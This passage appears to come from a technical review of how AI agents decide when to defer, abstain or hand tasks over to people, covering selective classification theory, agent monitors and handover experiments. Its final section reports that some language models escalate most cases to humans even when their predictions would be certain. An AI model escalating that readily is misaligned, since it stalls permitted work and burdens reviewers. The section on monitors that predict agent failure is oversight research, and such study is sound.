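The formula for b assumes that the N accepted cases are random draws from the same population as the cases the classifier will accept in use. The refund shop could certify its threshold of 0.9 in its home market, where the agent's selective risk is 2%. In the new market, where the agent scored hard requests at 0.95, the same threshold gave a selective risk of 24.4%. The certificate would hold only for the home market. Conformal prediction has the same weakness.

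### Never being wrong

In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed a stricter standard than a low error rate, which they called learning "reliably and usefully". The learner must make no errors on new cases and abstain on few of them, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues recount in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Kivinen showed in 1990 that this standard is too strict even without a distribution shift, because learning a rule as simple as "inside this rectangle" can take exponentially many examples.

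To guarantee that it makes no errors, a learner must act only when every rule that fits its training data gives the same answer. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed this kind of error-free classification in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Coverage, the share of cases the learner acts on, depends on how many rules are possible. If the shop's returns policy must be one of 50 known policies, past decisions soon eliminate most of the wrong ones, and the agent can handle nearly every case. With a richer set of possible rules, the agent may have to abstain on every case. Kalai and Kanade point out in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) that this can happen even when the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

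For example, suppose that every case is a point on a circle, that the true rule separates positive from negative cases with a straight line, and that all the training points happen to be negative. For any new point, some line separates it from all the training points. A rule that labels the new point positive therefore fits the data as well as one that labels it negative, so the learner has to abstain. Coverage stays at zero no matter how many training examples there are.

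### Limiting errors after any shift

Goldwasser and colleagues asked what a learner can promise if it may make a few errors but can assume nothing about how the mix of cases has changed. Their learner receives labelled cases from the source setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting. With high probability, it must satisfy

(deferral rate in the source setting) + (error rate in the new setting) ≤ ε

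for every possible pair of settings. They do assume that the correct answer to any particular case stays the same, and that it follows some rule in a known class. A shop that stops refunding opened software violates the first of these assumptions.

The Rejectron algorithm starts by training a classifier in the usual way. It then searches for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It defers the cases where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more rivals. At that point, the classifier can be wrong on only a few of the new cases it still handles, because otherwise the true rule, which fits all the old cases, would itself be a rival. Deferring these disagreements adds very few deferrals in the source setting, because the rivals agree with the classifier on old cases.

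The learner has to see the new cases before it decides which to defer. Otherwise a spammer who found one image that the classifier gets wrong could send it thousands of times, and a fixed rule would accept every copy. Rejectron can catch this because a rival classifier that labels that one image differently now differs on thousands of cases. This requires the agent to work in batches or go back over its earlier decisions. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the algorithm that needs no labels kept accuracy high, and most of the cases it deferred were capitals.

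Protection against any shift also takes more data. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way (three for straight lines in a plane). With n examples and no shift, the achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n. Under an arbitrary shift, it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can meet their requirement at a faster rate. With 10,000 examples for each unit of d, the error is about 0.01% with no shift and 1% under an arbitrary shift, ignoring constants and logarithms. If even the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and deferrals much below √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

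This guarantee applies to errors as a share of all new cases, so it does not limit selective risk. With ε at 2%, the agent makes at most 20 errors in 1,000 requests. But if it handles only 50 of those requests, 20 errors would be a selective risk of 40%.

### Why nobody can promise few deferrals

The requirement limits deferrals only in the source setting, although the agent will work in the new one. No method can limit deferrals in the new setting without assuming something about how the two settings are related.

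Suppose an electronics shop starts selling live plants, and refund requests for plants make up a share u of its new cases. The shop's records are consistent with two policies that agree on all electronics, but one refunds every plant and the other refunds none. The agent's data is the same under either policy, so it makes the same decisions whichever is true. Every plant request it handles is therefore an error under one of the two policies.

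If the plant requests it handles make up a share h of all cases, its error rates under the two policies add up to at least h. Under one of them, the error rate must be at least h/2. To keep errors at or below ε whichever policy is true, the agent can handle plant requests amounting to no more than 2ε of all cases. It must therefore defer at least

u − 2ε

of all its cases. If every new request is about plants and ε is 2%, the agent has to defer at least 96% of them.

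The argument applies to any algorithm and any confidence score, because a better score would still come from the same data. Additional information could rule out one of the policies, such as a few labelled plant requests or the knowledge that the shop treats plants like other perishable goods.

### The distance between settings

Deferrals can be limited in the new setting if it isn't too different from the old one. The total variation distance between two settings is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of cases. It is 0 if the settings are identical and 1 if no case can occur in both. The cases that an agent defers are one such set, so

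deferral rate in the new setting ≤ deferral rate in the source setting + total variation distance

When the refund desk's mix changed from 800 easy requests and 200 hard ones to 200 easy and 800 hard, the distance was 0.6. The agent with accurate scores deferred 20% of requests before the change and 80% after it, the maximum the inequality allows.

Kalai and Kanade express the same idea in costs. Their method chooses which new cases to defer so as to minimise the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training data could cause. If an error costs 1 and a deferral costs α, the expected loss per new case is at most

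α × (total variation distance) + (2d × log₂ 3n) ÷ n

The second term is the usual one for learning without a shift, so this method avoids the slower √(d/n) rate. It does this because it minimises cost in the new setting and sets no separate limit on deferrals in the old one. At the refund desk's prices, α is 0.1. If an agent met the theorem's assumptions, a distance of 0.6 would add at most $1.20 to the cost of a request.

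A large distance doesn't always call for more deferral. Kalai and Kanade give the example of new cases that come from only half the range of the old ones. The distance is 0.5, but the agent has trained on cases like all the new ones, and its error rate can at most double. At the refund desk, hard requests became four times as common, so the error rate of an agent that never deferred could at most quadruple, and it rose from 7.6% to 24.4%. Kalai and Kanade therefore also prove a bound that counts only the amount by which cases exceed k times their old frequency, but multiplies the ordinary error term by k. If the agent was already very accurate, accepting a few times as many errors can be much better than deferring half the work.

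Total variation distance is also hard to estimate from samples when cases are as varied as customers' emails. A shop that wants to forecast its deferral rate would probably learn more by running the agent on a few hundred of the new requests.

### Stopping partway through a task

An agent's task is a series of decisions, and each action affects what the agent faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to such tasks, for agents that learn by imitating an expert. The agent has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the source setting, but only of the situations in the new setting. For instance, a driving system might learn from cars with full sensors in one city and have only dashcam footage from another, with no record of the steering.

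Goel and colleagues want the agent to be complete and sound. A complete agent rarely stops in the source setting. A sound agent does not do much worse than the expert would in the new setting before it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm considers every policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) that matches all the expert's recorded actions. It picks one as the agent's base policy and a few others as validators. The agent follows the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. For example, if the expert drove only on dry roads, the matching policies may all brake at the same point on dry roads but at different points on ice. That disagreement means the recordings don't settle what the expert would do on ice.

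The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task. If K + 1 policies are drawn at random from the same pool and run on one recording, at most one can disagree with the base policy before all the others do, and each is equally likely to be that one. The chance that a particular policy disagrees before the other K do is therefore at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% with 19 validators. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to turn this into a way of choosing validators that works whichever policy is the expert's. The agent then nearly always stops before it would depart from what the expert would do. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would also work, but in their analysis the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

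With m source recordings, the share of tasks in which the agent stops is at most Z/m in the source setting, where Z grows with the number of validators and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. In the new setting,

stopping rate ≤ Z/m + D

where D is the total variation distance between the sequences of situations that the expert goes through in the two settings. If the source rate is at most 2% and D is 0.6, the bound is 62%. An agent that hands over one task in 50 during testing could hand over three in five after deployment without breaking the guarantee.

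Because D compares whole tasks, small differences at each step add up. Suppose each step has a 4.5% chance of producing a situation that never occurs in the source setting, and nothing else has changed. D is then 1 − 0.955²⁰, or 0.60, for tasks of 20 steps, and 0.99 for tasks of 100 steps. At 100 steps the bound is 101%, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem also requires far more data than most developers have. For a class of a million policies, about as many as 20 yes-or-no options can produce, guaranteeing a source rate of 2% with 95% confidence takes about 98,000 recordings at a reasonable choice of the algorithm's main parameter. Even with as many recordings from the new setting, the agent's extra loss before stopping could be up to 22% of the worst possible loss on a task.

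### Five simulated environments

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version of SeqRejectron that learned from only 30 recordings, so these theoretical limits do not apply to it. When the agent stopped, the expert, a program trained in both settings, took over for the rest of the episode. Some of the policies choose actions partly at random, and two such policies can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. The agent therefore stopped when the accumulated difference exceeded a threshold. Goel and colleagues set that threshold using source episodes alone, aiming to hand over no more than 5% of them.

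The last column shows how much of the gap between the unaided agent and the expert the handovers closed in the new setting.

| Environment | What changed | Source episodes handed over | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
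| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 1.6% | 51% |

The agents recognised trouble well, but these figures don't measure how much work they still did themselves. In Pendulum, a single validator disagreed with the agent at some point in 96% of the new episodes, so the expert probably took over in nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large shift can make the agent stop in almost every episode. They also assume an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

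Carefully selecting validators mattered less than the theory might suggest. It made a large difference only in Pendulum, where, with 5% of source episodes handed over, the selected validators left 0.2% of the gap and randomly chosen ones left 27%. In the other four environments, random validators did about as well as selected ones, and so did a simple rule based on how many candidate policies disagreed with the agent.

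The validators' ability to disagree in unfamiliar situations mattered more. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, validators trained to differ from the agent on the new recordings closed 51% of the gap, compared with only 16% for validators that were near-copies of the agent. Several copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the agent is right.

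Under some shifts, handing over helped little or not at all. When the walker's motors kept 60% of their torque, or when there was wind, handovers closed 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode, they closed none of it, because the situations that followed looked like those in the source setting. In Space Invaders, with an expert that always took its most likely action, a late handover did worse than none. An expert that takes over after the position is lost can do little to recover it.

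### Learning by asking a mentor

The agents discussed so far finish learning before they start work. An agent that kept learning on the job might ask many questions in its first weeks and few later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when learning this way is safe. At each step their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and the agent's chance of avoiding one over the whole job is the product of its chances at each step. The agent never observes how risky its own actions were.

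The first result is negative. If any agent asks the mentor for help at a rate that falls towards zero as the job gets longer, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches certainty, even if the mentor would be sure to avoid one.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which one is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the job has a million steps, and a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes over the whole job. Its chance of completing the job safely is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

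The result means that an agent can avoid asking constantly only if it has some reason to believe that what it learned from one question applies to other cases.

Plaut and colleagues supply that reason with an assumption they call local generalization. For an input x and an earlier input x′,

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety, in x, of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

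where L is a constant. In other words, what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe in this one. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, and that this policy belongs to a known class simple enough for an ordinary online learner to master. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated on particular points.

Their agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, asks the mentor at random times to update the weights, and otherwise follows a policy drawn from the set. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever taken the same action in a similar enough case, and asks if not. The random questions keep mistakes infrequent, and the check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the job gets longer, the rate of asking and the added risk compared with the mentor both approach zero, so an agent with a reckless mentor will learn to be about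 as reckless.

In that model the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its performance is judged on the inputs it actually meets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that also have work to do, in settings where an action can permanently close off options. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If one early choice leads permanently to a good state and the other to a bad one, an agent that chooses wrongly loses reward at every later step. They prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe well enough in the first model also earns nearly as much as the mentor in this one. Its average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero.

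### How realistic the assumptions are

The rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. In the 2025 result, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps | Steps until the share is 10% |
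|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

An agent taking one step per second would need about 300 trillion years to complete 10²² steps. These are upper limits, and an agent whose cases cluster together could ask much less often. But one of the factors left out can itself grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A language model's internal description of a situation has thousands of dimensions, although the situations in any one job probably vary in far fewer ways. Plaut and colleagues say that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded cases would help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to learn about every region by asking.

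Local generalization is plausible for many physical tasks but harder to defend for rules and code. A refund request may be valid on day 30 but not on day 31, and one stray space in a delete command can erase everything on the disk instead of a single folder. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. They reply that a good description of the situation would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The agent doesn't need to have that description, but it must be able to measure distances in it exactly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. The results of Kamath and colleagues and of Heng and Soh showed that real detectors are far from perfect. Some assumption of this kind is still unavoidable, because without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's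 policy is easy to learn.

The agent must also see everything relevant about its situation. A refund agent that can't see a customer's earlier fraud may treat two requests as identical even though the mentor, who knows the history, would pay one and refuse the other.

The proofs assume a mentor who is available at every step and whose answers follow the same policy no matter how many questions the agent has already asked. This may be the least realistic assumption for a busy workplace. A person who has approved several hundred requests that day may answer the next one less carefully than the first.

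## Choosing the moment to hand over within a task

An agent that plans a trip or repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and it could hand over to a person at any of them. An early mistake can mislead it for the rest of the task. If a refund agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 3, everything it reads afterwards concerns that order, so its later decisions can be wrong even when they are confident and consistent with one another. A person who takes over at step 30 has to undo the damage as well as finish the job. Handing over at the first doubt avoids this, but doubts can arise many times in a long task.

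### How small rates add up

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of asking a person at each step, independent of the other steps. It has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 steps without asking, so 87% of 100-step tasks are interrupted at least once, compared with 33% of 20-step tasks. If a user wants nine out of ten 100-step tasks to finish without a question, the agent can ask at only about one step in 950.

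Errors add up in the same way. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong makes at least one error in 63% of 100-step tasks. A higher threshold would catch more of these errors but also interrupt more tasks.

Treating requests as independent is a simplification that probably overstates how many tasks are interrupted, because doubts tend to cluster when a task is going badly. If requests came in groups of ten, the same 2% of steps would interrupt only 20% of the tasks.

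*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early robotic system that asks for help. A language model lists possible next steps, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one option remains, the robot asks a person to choose. The usual conformal guarantee doesn't hold over several steps, because the robot's actions affect the situations it faces later. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one calibration case and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step. The resulting cutoff applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete task.

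In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The target was 75% success, and the arm achieved 74% over 50 trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, close to the 93% expected if the three steps in each trial were independent. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday tasks might need less help. But the method guarantees only a success rate and doesn't limit how often the robot asks. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with the weaker GPT-3.5 kept the share of correct plans on target, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

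A developer who wants to limit interruptions per task has to base the threshold on whole tasks. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this in *LEASH* for small models that operate a computer and can hand over to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. Their uncertainty score, like Heng and Soh's, compares the model's internal state with its past successes and failures. To hand over 30% of tasks, for example, they would take the highest score each practice task reached at any step and set the threshold so that 30% of those scores exceed it. At equal handover rates, their agents completed 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks than agents that handed over at random.

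Such a threshold still depends on the length of the practice tasks. If steps are independent, a threshold that interrupts 10% of 100-step tasks will interrupt 27% of 300-step tasks, even if the steps are no harder.

### Handing over as a stopping problem

In mathematics, an optimal stopping problem is a repeated choice between acting now and waiting for more information. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies this idea to a weak model that can hand its work to a stronger one partway through a task. The helper is another model, as in most experiments on timing, but the reasoning also applies when the helper is a person.

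The agent keeps a running estimate b of its chance of success. Each new signal, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word, changes this estimate. Suppose the agent starts at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, and sees a signal that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds fall to 3 to 4, or 43%. A second such signal brings them to 3 to 8, or 27%. This arithmetic assumes the signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. Real signals overlap, so the estimate tends to become too extreme.

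Let E be the cost of a wrong final result, L the cost of a handover, q the helper's chance of success, k the number of steps left and c the cost of each step. Handing over now has an expected cost of L + (1 − q) × E. Finishing alone has an expected cost of k × c + (1 − b) × E. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − L/E + k × c/E

With no steps left, the threshold is q − L/E, the same as for a single decision with a fallible reviewer.

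This comparison leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding again. On average the next signal leaves b where it is, because an agent that expected its estimate to rise should already have raised it. But a particular signal may move b far enough to change the decision, and that possibility makes waiting worthwhile. The full rule compares the cost of handing over now with

c + expected cost from the next step onwards

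and Shaikh calculates its thresholds by working backwards from the last step.

In a simulation, the difference was large. Tasks had 40 steps, the agent started at 60%, the helper was right 90% of the time, and the costs were 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for a step. The simple rule starts with a threshold of 0.83, so it handed over 62% of tasks after a single signal and 68% in all. The full rule keeps its threshold below 0.1 until the last step, where it jumps to 0.75. It handed over only 40% of tasks, and 96% of final answers were right, compared with 93% under the simple rule. (Both beat the helper's own 90% because the simulated helper does as well on hard tasks as on easy ones.)

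The simulated agent lost little by waiting because nothing it did before the end could cause harm. When Shaikh raised the penalty for each step to 0.02, the threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the agent should hand over almost immediately. An agent that sends emails or deletes files is arguably closer to this case whenever its next action can't be undone.

The formula also treats q as constant, but it can fall as the agent uses up time or leaves the task in a worse state. If ten more steps at the refund desk lowered a reviewer's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.7, they would add 0.2 × $20 = $4 to the expected cost of handing over, twice the price of a review. SeqRejectron's late handovers in Space Invaders had the same problem.

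### When the estimate of success is wrong

Shaikh proves that, for the simple rule,

expected excess cost ≤ E × average gap between the estimated and true values of b

An error in the estimate changes the decision only if the estimated and true values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. At the threshold, both choices cost the same, and the difference in cost grows by E for each unit b moves away from it. The loss from a wrong decision is therefore at most E times the error in the estimate. If the refund agent's estimates were off by 0.1 on average, the errors would cost at most $2 a task.

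Here the "true" value is the best estimate anyone could make from the same signals, so calibration alone doesn't make the gap small.

Failures that look like successes do the most damage. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%. The agent asked for less help even though it needed more, as happened at the refund desk in its new market.

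Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this. When both rules used exact estimates, replacing the simple rule with the full one cut the combined penalty for errors, steps and handovers from about 0.195 to 0.151 per task. An agent with excellent estimates can still hand over far too often if its rule ignores the value of waiting.

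Shaikh also ran a small test with real models on 257 programming exercises. The weaker model solved 62% of them and the stronger one 81%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the weaker model handed over 37% of the exercises, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 75%. The pair used no more computation than the weaker model alone, because stopping failing attempts early saved as much computation as the handovers used. The test did not use the full stopping rule, so the value of waiting remains untested on real models.

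The stronger model also failed 43 of the 97 exercises that the weaker model failed. Even a perfect forecast of the weaker model's failures would have sent those 43 to a model that couldn't solve them.

### Risk of failure and the value of help

The chance that an agent will fail describes what happens if it continues. As in "learning to defer", the decision to hand over depends on how much better things would go with help:

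intervention value = expected result if someone steps in − expected result if the agent continues

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two cases that have the same 0.82 risk of failure. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, continuing is worth about −0.64 in each. In case A, a helper can still rescue the task, so a handover with a penalty of 0.05 is worth up to 0.95. In case B, nobody can rescue it, so a handover is worth −1.05 and the best choice is to give up, which is worth zero. A rule based only on the risk has to treat the two cases alike.

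Two cases with the same risk score still share a score after recalibration, so recalibrating can't separate them. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated an agent's confidence score, its average calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006. Even after they chose new thresholds, the decisions were no better than before.

This is compatible with Shaikh's bound, which assumes that the helper is equally likely to succeed on every task. Under that assumption, the decision to hand over depends only on the agent's own chance of success. When there are some failures the helper can't fix, even a perfectly accurate estimate of the agent's chance of failure isn't enough, because the decision also depends on the helper's chance of success on that task.

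Ordinary records show only the result of the action the agent took. To find out what the alternatives would have achieved, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where they could replay a task exactly. They replayed the task to a chosen point, checked that each step matched the original, and then tried continuing, handing over to the simulator's built-in planner, and giving up from there. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and giving up was best 48% of the time, and no score distinguished the two cases.

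Zhang and colleagues used the recorded results to train a controller, the program that decides at each point whether the agent continues, hands over or gives up. In use, the controller uses only what has happened so far and does not try out the alternatives. To isolate the effect of the training target, they kept the inputs, the type of model and the threshold search the same, and changed only what the model learned to predict. Regret is the average loss compared with the best of the three actions.

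| What the model learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Result of continuing | 0.451 |
| Intervention value | 0.152 |
| Whether the helper would succeed | 0.124 |
| Result of handing over | 0.094 |
| Results of continuing and of handing over (two models) | 0.069 |

Intervention value alone was not the best target because it can't identify hopeless tasks. The difference between continuing and handing over is close to zero whether both would fail or both would succeed. Predicting the two outcomes separately avoids this problem.

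Zhang and colleagues then tested controllers live on 300 new tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 as the helper. The net score is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for giving up, minus 0.05 for a handover and 0.01 for each step.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Success | Failure | Gave up | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.39 |
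| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.15 |
| Controller trained on intervention outcomes | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.02 |

The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over about a quarter fewer tasks than the one that responded to risk, and completed more. It also did better than handing over everything, presumably because the weaker agent could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 failed. But the best controller's net score was only 0.03 higher than the −0.01 that giving up at the first opportunity would have scored. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better moments to hand over from that of choosing better tasks to abandon.

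### What the gain depends on

The advantage was much smaller outside ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the controller trained on outcomes had 0.076 less regret than the one triggered by risk, compared with 0.396 less in the equivalent ALFWorld test. The reduction was 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The HotpotQA figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

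On these two reasoning benchmarks, "help" meant that the same model answered again with a calculator or a search tool. Such weak help leaves little to gain from choosing the right moment. Zhang and colleagues checked this by assuming the helper was always correct. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA, so the risk score may already have been adequate on HotpotQA.

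With a perfect helper, the agent can also decide when to hand over from the risk of failure alone. In the modified test, a handover is always worth 0.9, while continuing with failure probability p is worth 1 − 1.5p, so the agent should hand over whenever p exceeds 1/15. Intervention value therefore matters most when helpers often fail, or when the agent can get a task into a state that nobody can repair. For example, a clerk who can settle any refund request is close to a perfect helper, but an engineer called in halfway through a botched database migration may be unable to fix it.

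The method would take a lot of work to apply to people, because each training example requires the helper to continue the task from a given point, and most real work can't be rewound to that point. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra trials by choosing those with the most uncertain predictions. They also trained and ran their controllers in the same kind of simulated household. A change of setting could make predictions about the helper wrong, as it does with predictions about the agent.

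### Accurate alarms that don't prevent failure

A warning can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to watch an agent and predict whether it would fail. The model's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to what the agent read. On HotpotQA, both kinds of intervention cut the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Two other agents did no better with the interventions than without them.

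To see how this is possible, let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). For MiniMax, spoiled tasks outnumbered rescued ones by about seven to one. In ALFWorld, a pilot with another agent gave r = 12% and d = 56%, so intervening should help only above a failure rate of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the better of the two mechanisms raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

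Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Even with perfect predictions, intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by just 4 to 8 points. Always choosing the better of two completed runs would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before switching it on. This check is sensible but rough, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of the 50 tasks, too few to estimate d with any precision.

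The agent stayed in charge after these interventions, so the results apply most directly to questions and corrections after which it continues the task. In a full handover, the agent has no correction to act on, but the task can still go wrong if the person taking over doesn't know what the agent has already done.

A high AUROC may also be a poor measure of how well a predictor judges the run in progress. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined 3,492 attempts by seven models to fix software issues. Predictors that read the first 20 steps of an attempt had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models had failed the same issue reached 0.92. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for the difficulty of the issue and the general ability of the model, reading the attempt did not measurably improve prediction.

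A retry can fix an unlucky attempt and a stronger model can fix a failure caused by a weak one, but a hard issue may have to be passed to a person or abandoned. In this study, 45% of the failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so switching between models could not have helped. An alarm that mostly reflects an issue's difficulty could still be useful for deciding when to call in a person. But if watching the attempt doesn't improve the prediction, the agent might as well hand over at the start, before it has changed anything. The study tested fairly simple predictors on only one set of issues, so better monitors may get more information from the run itself.

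### An unfamiliar expert in a new environment

Agents often have to choose when to hand over without any practice. A developer may have trained an agent on tasks it mastered alone, and the agent needs an expert only after the setting changes. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control", to study this situation. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent or the expert acts, and it can return control to the agent later. The policy has to be ready before the agent has worked with the expert or seen the new tasks. The tasks include mazes, video games and robotic manipulation, and the experts are programs.

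Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, evaluating more than 2,600 policies. Some methods handed over to an expert when the agent's output probabilities suggested doubt, some when the situation looked unfamiliar, and some at random at a chosen rate. Each policy's score was its task reward minus a penalty for every step the expert took, averaged over a range of penalties.

Choosing a threshold is hard when the new tasks are unavailable, so Danesh and colleagues chose it using the old ones. They trained a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, had the original agent act as the expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the weakened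 copy suitably weak.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, partly because many of the 23 methods were close variants that split the wins. Handing over at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which is more telling. Scores based on output probabilities clearly beat the detector of unfamiliar situations in 10 environments, in line with what Kamath and colleagues found for question answering.

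Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a policy directly on the new tasks with the real expert. Methods without this access often performed much worse, especially in the video games and robotic tasks. Choosing among the candidate policies with full knowledge of the test conditions barely helped in most environments, but replacing them with policies trained on the new tasks improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In those 10, a better threshold on the same scores would not have closed the gap. The strongest policies usually took the situation itself as input, with or without the agent's internal signs of doubt, which suggests that an agent trained only to work alone may not develop a reliable signal of when it needs help.

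## How often models and agents defer

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agent's threshold for deferring. People who use language models as agents rarely set one. They give the model a task and the option to defer, and its training largely determines how often it does so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this tendency in eight models.

### Implicit thresholds

The eight models were a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: GPT-5, Qwen3.5, Llama and Mistral. Each had to predict decisions that people had really made. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

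Each case took two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it was shown its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Because the hint gave the accuracy of such a prediction, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could plot how often each model escalated against that accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the points to find each model's "implicit threshold", the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

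The last column of the table shows how many times worse an error would have to be than a review for that threshold to be right, calculated by applying Chow's rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
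| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if every prediction were certain to be right. These prompts did not mention costs, so the other six thresholds are not mistakes in themselves. But a company that replaced one of these models with another could multiply its reviewers' workload, even if it kept the same instructions.

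Neither a model's size nor its family predicts its escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5 mini escalates far less readily than the smaller GPT-5 nano. A single threshold is also a crude summary, since several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

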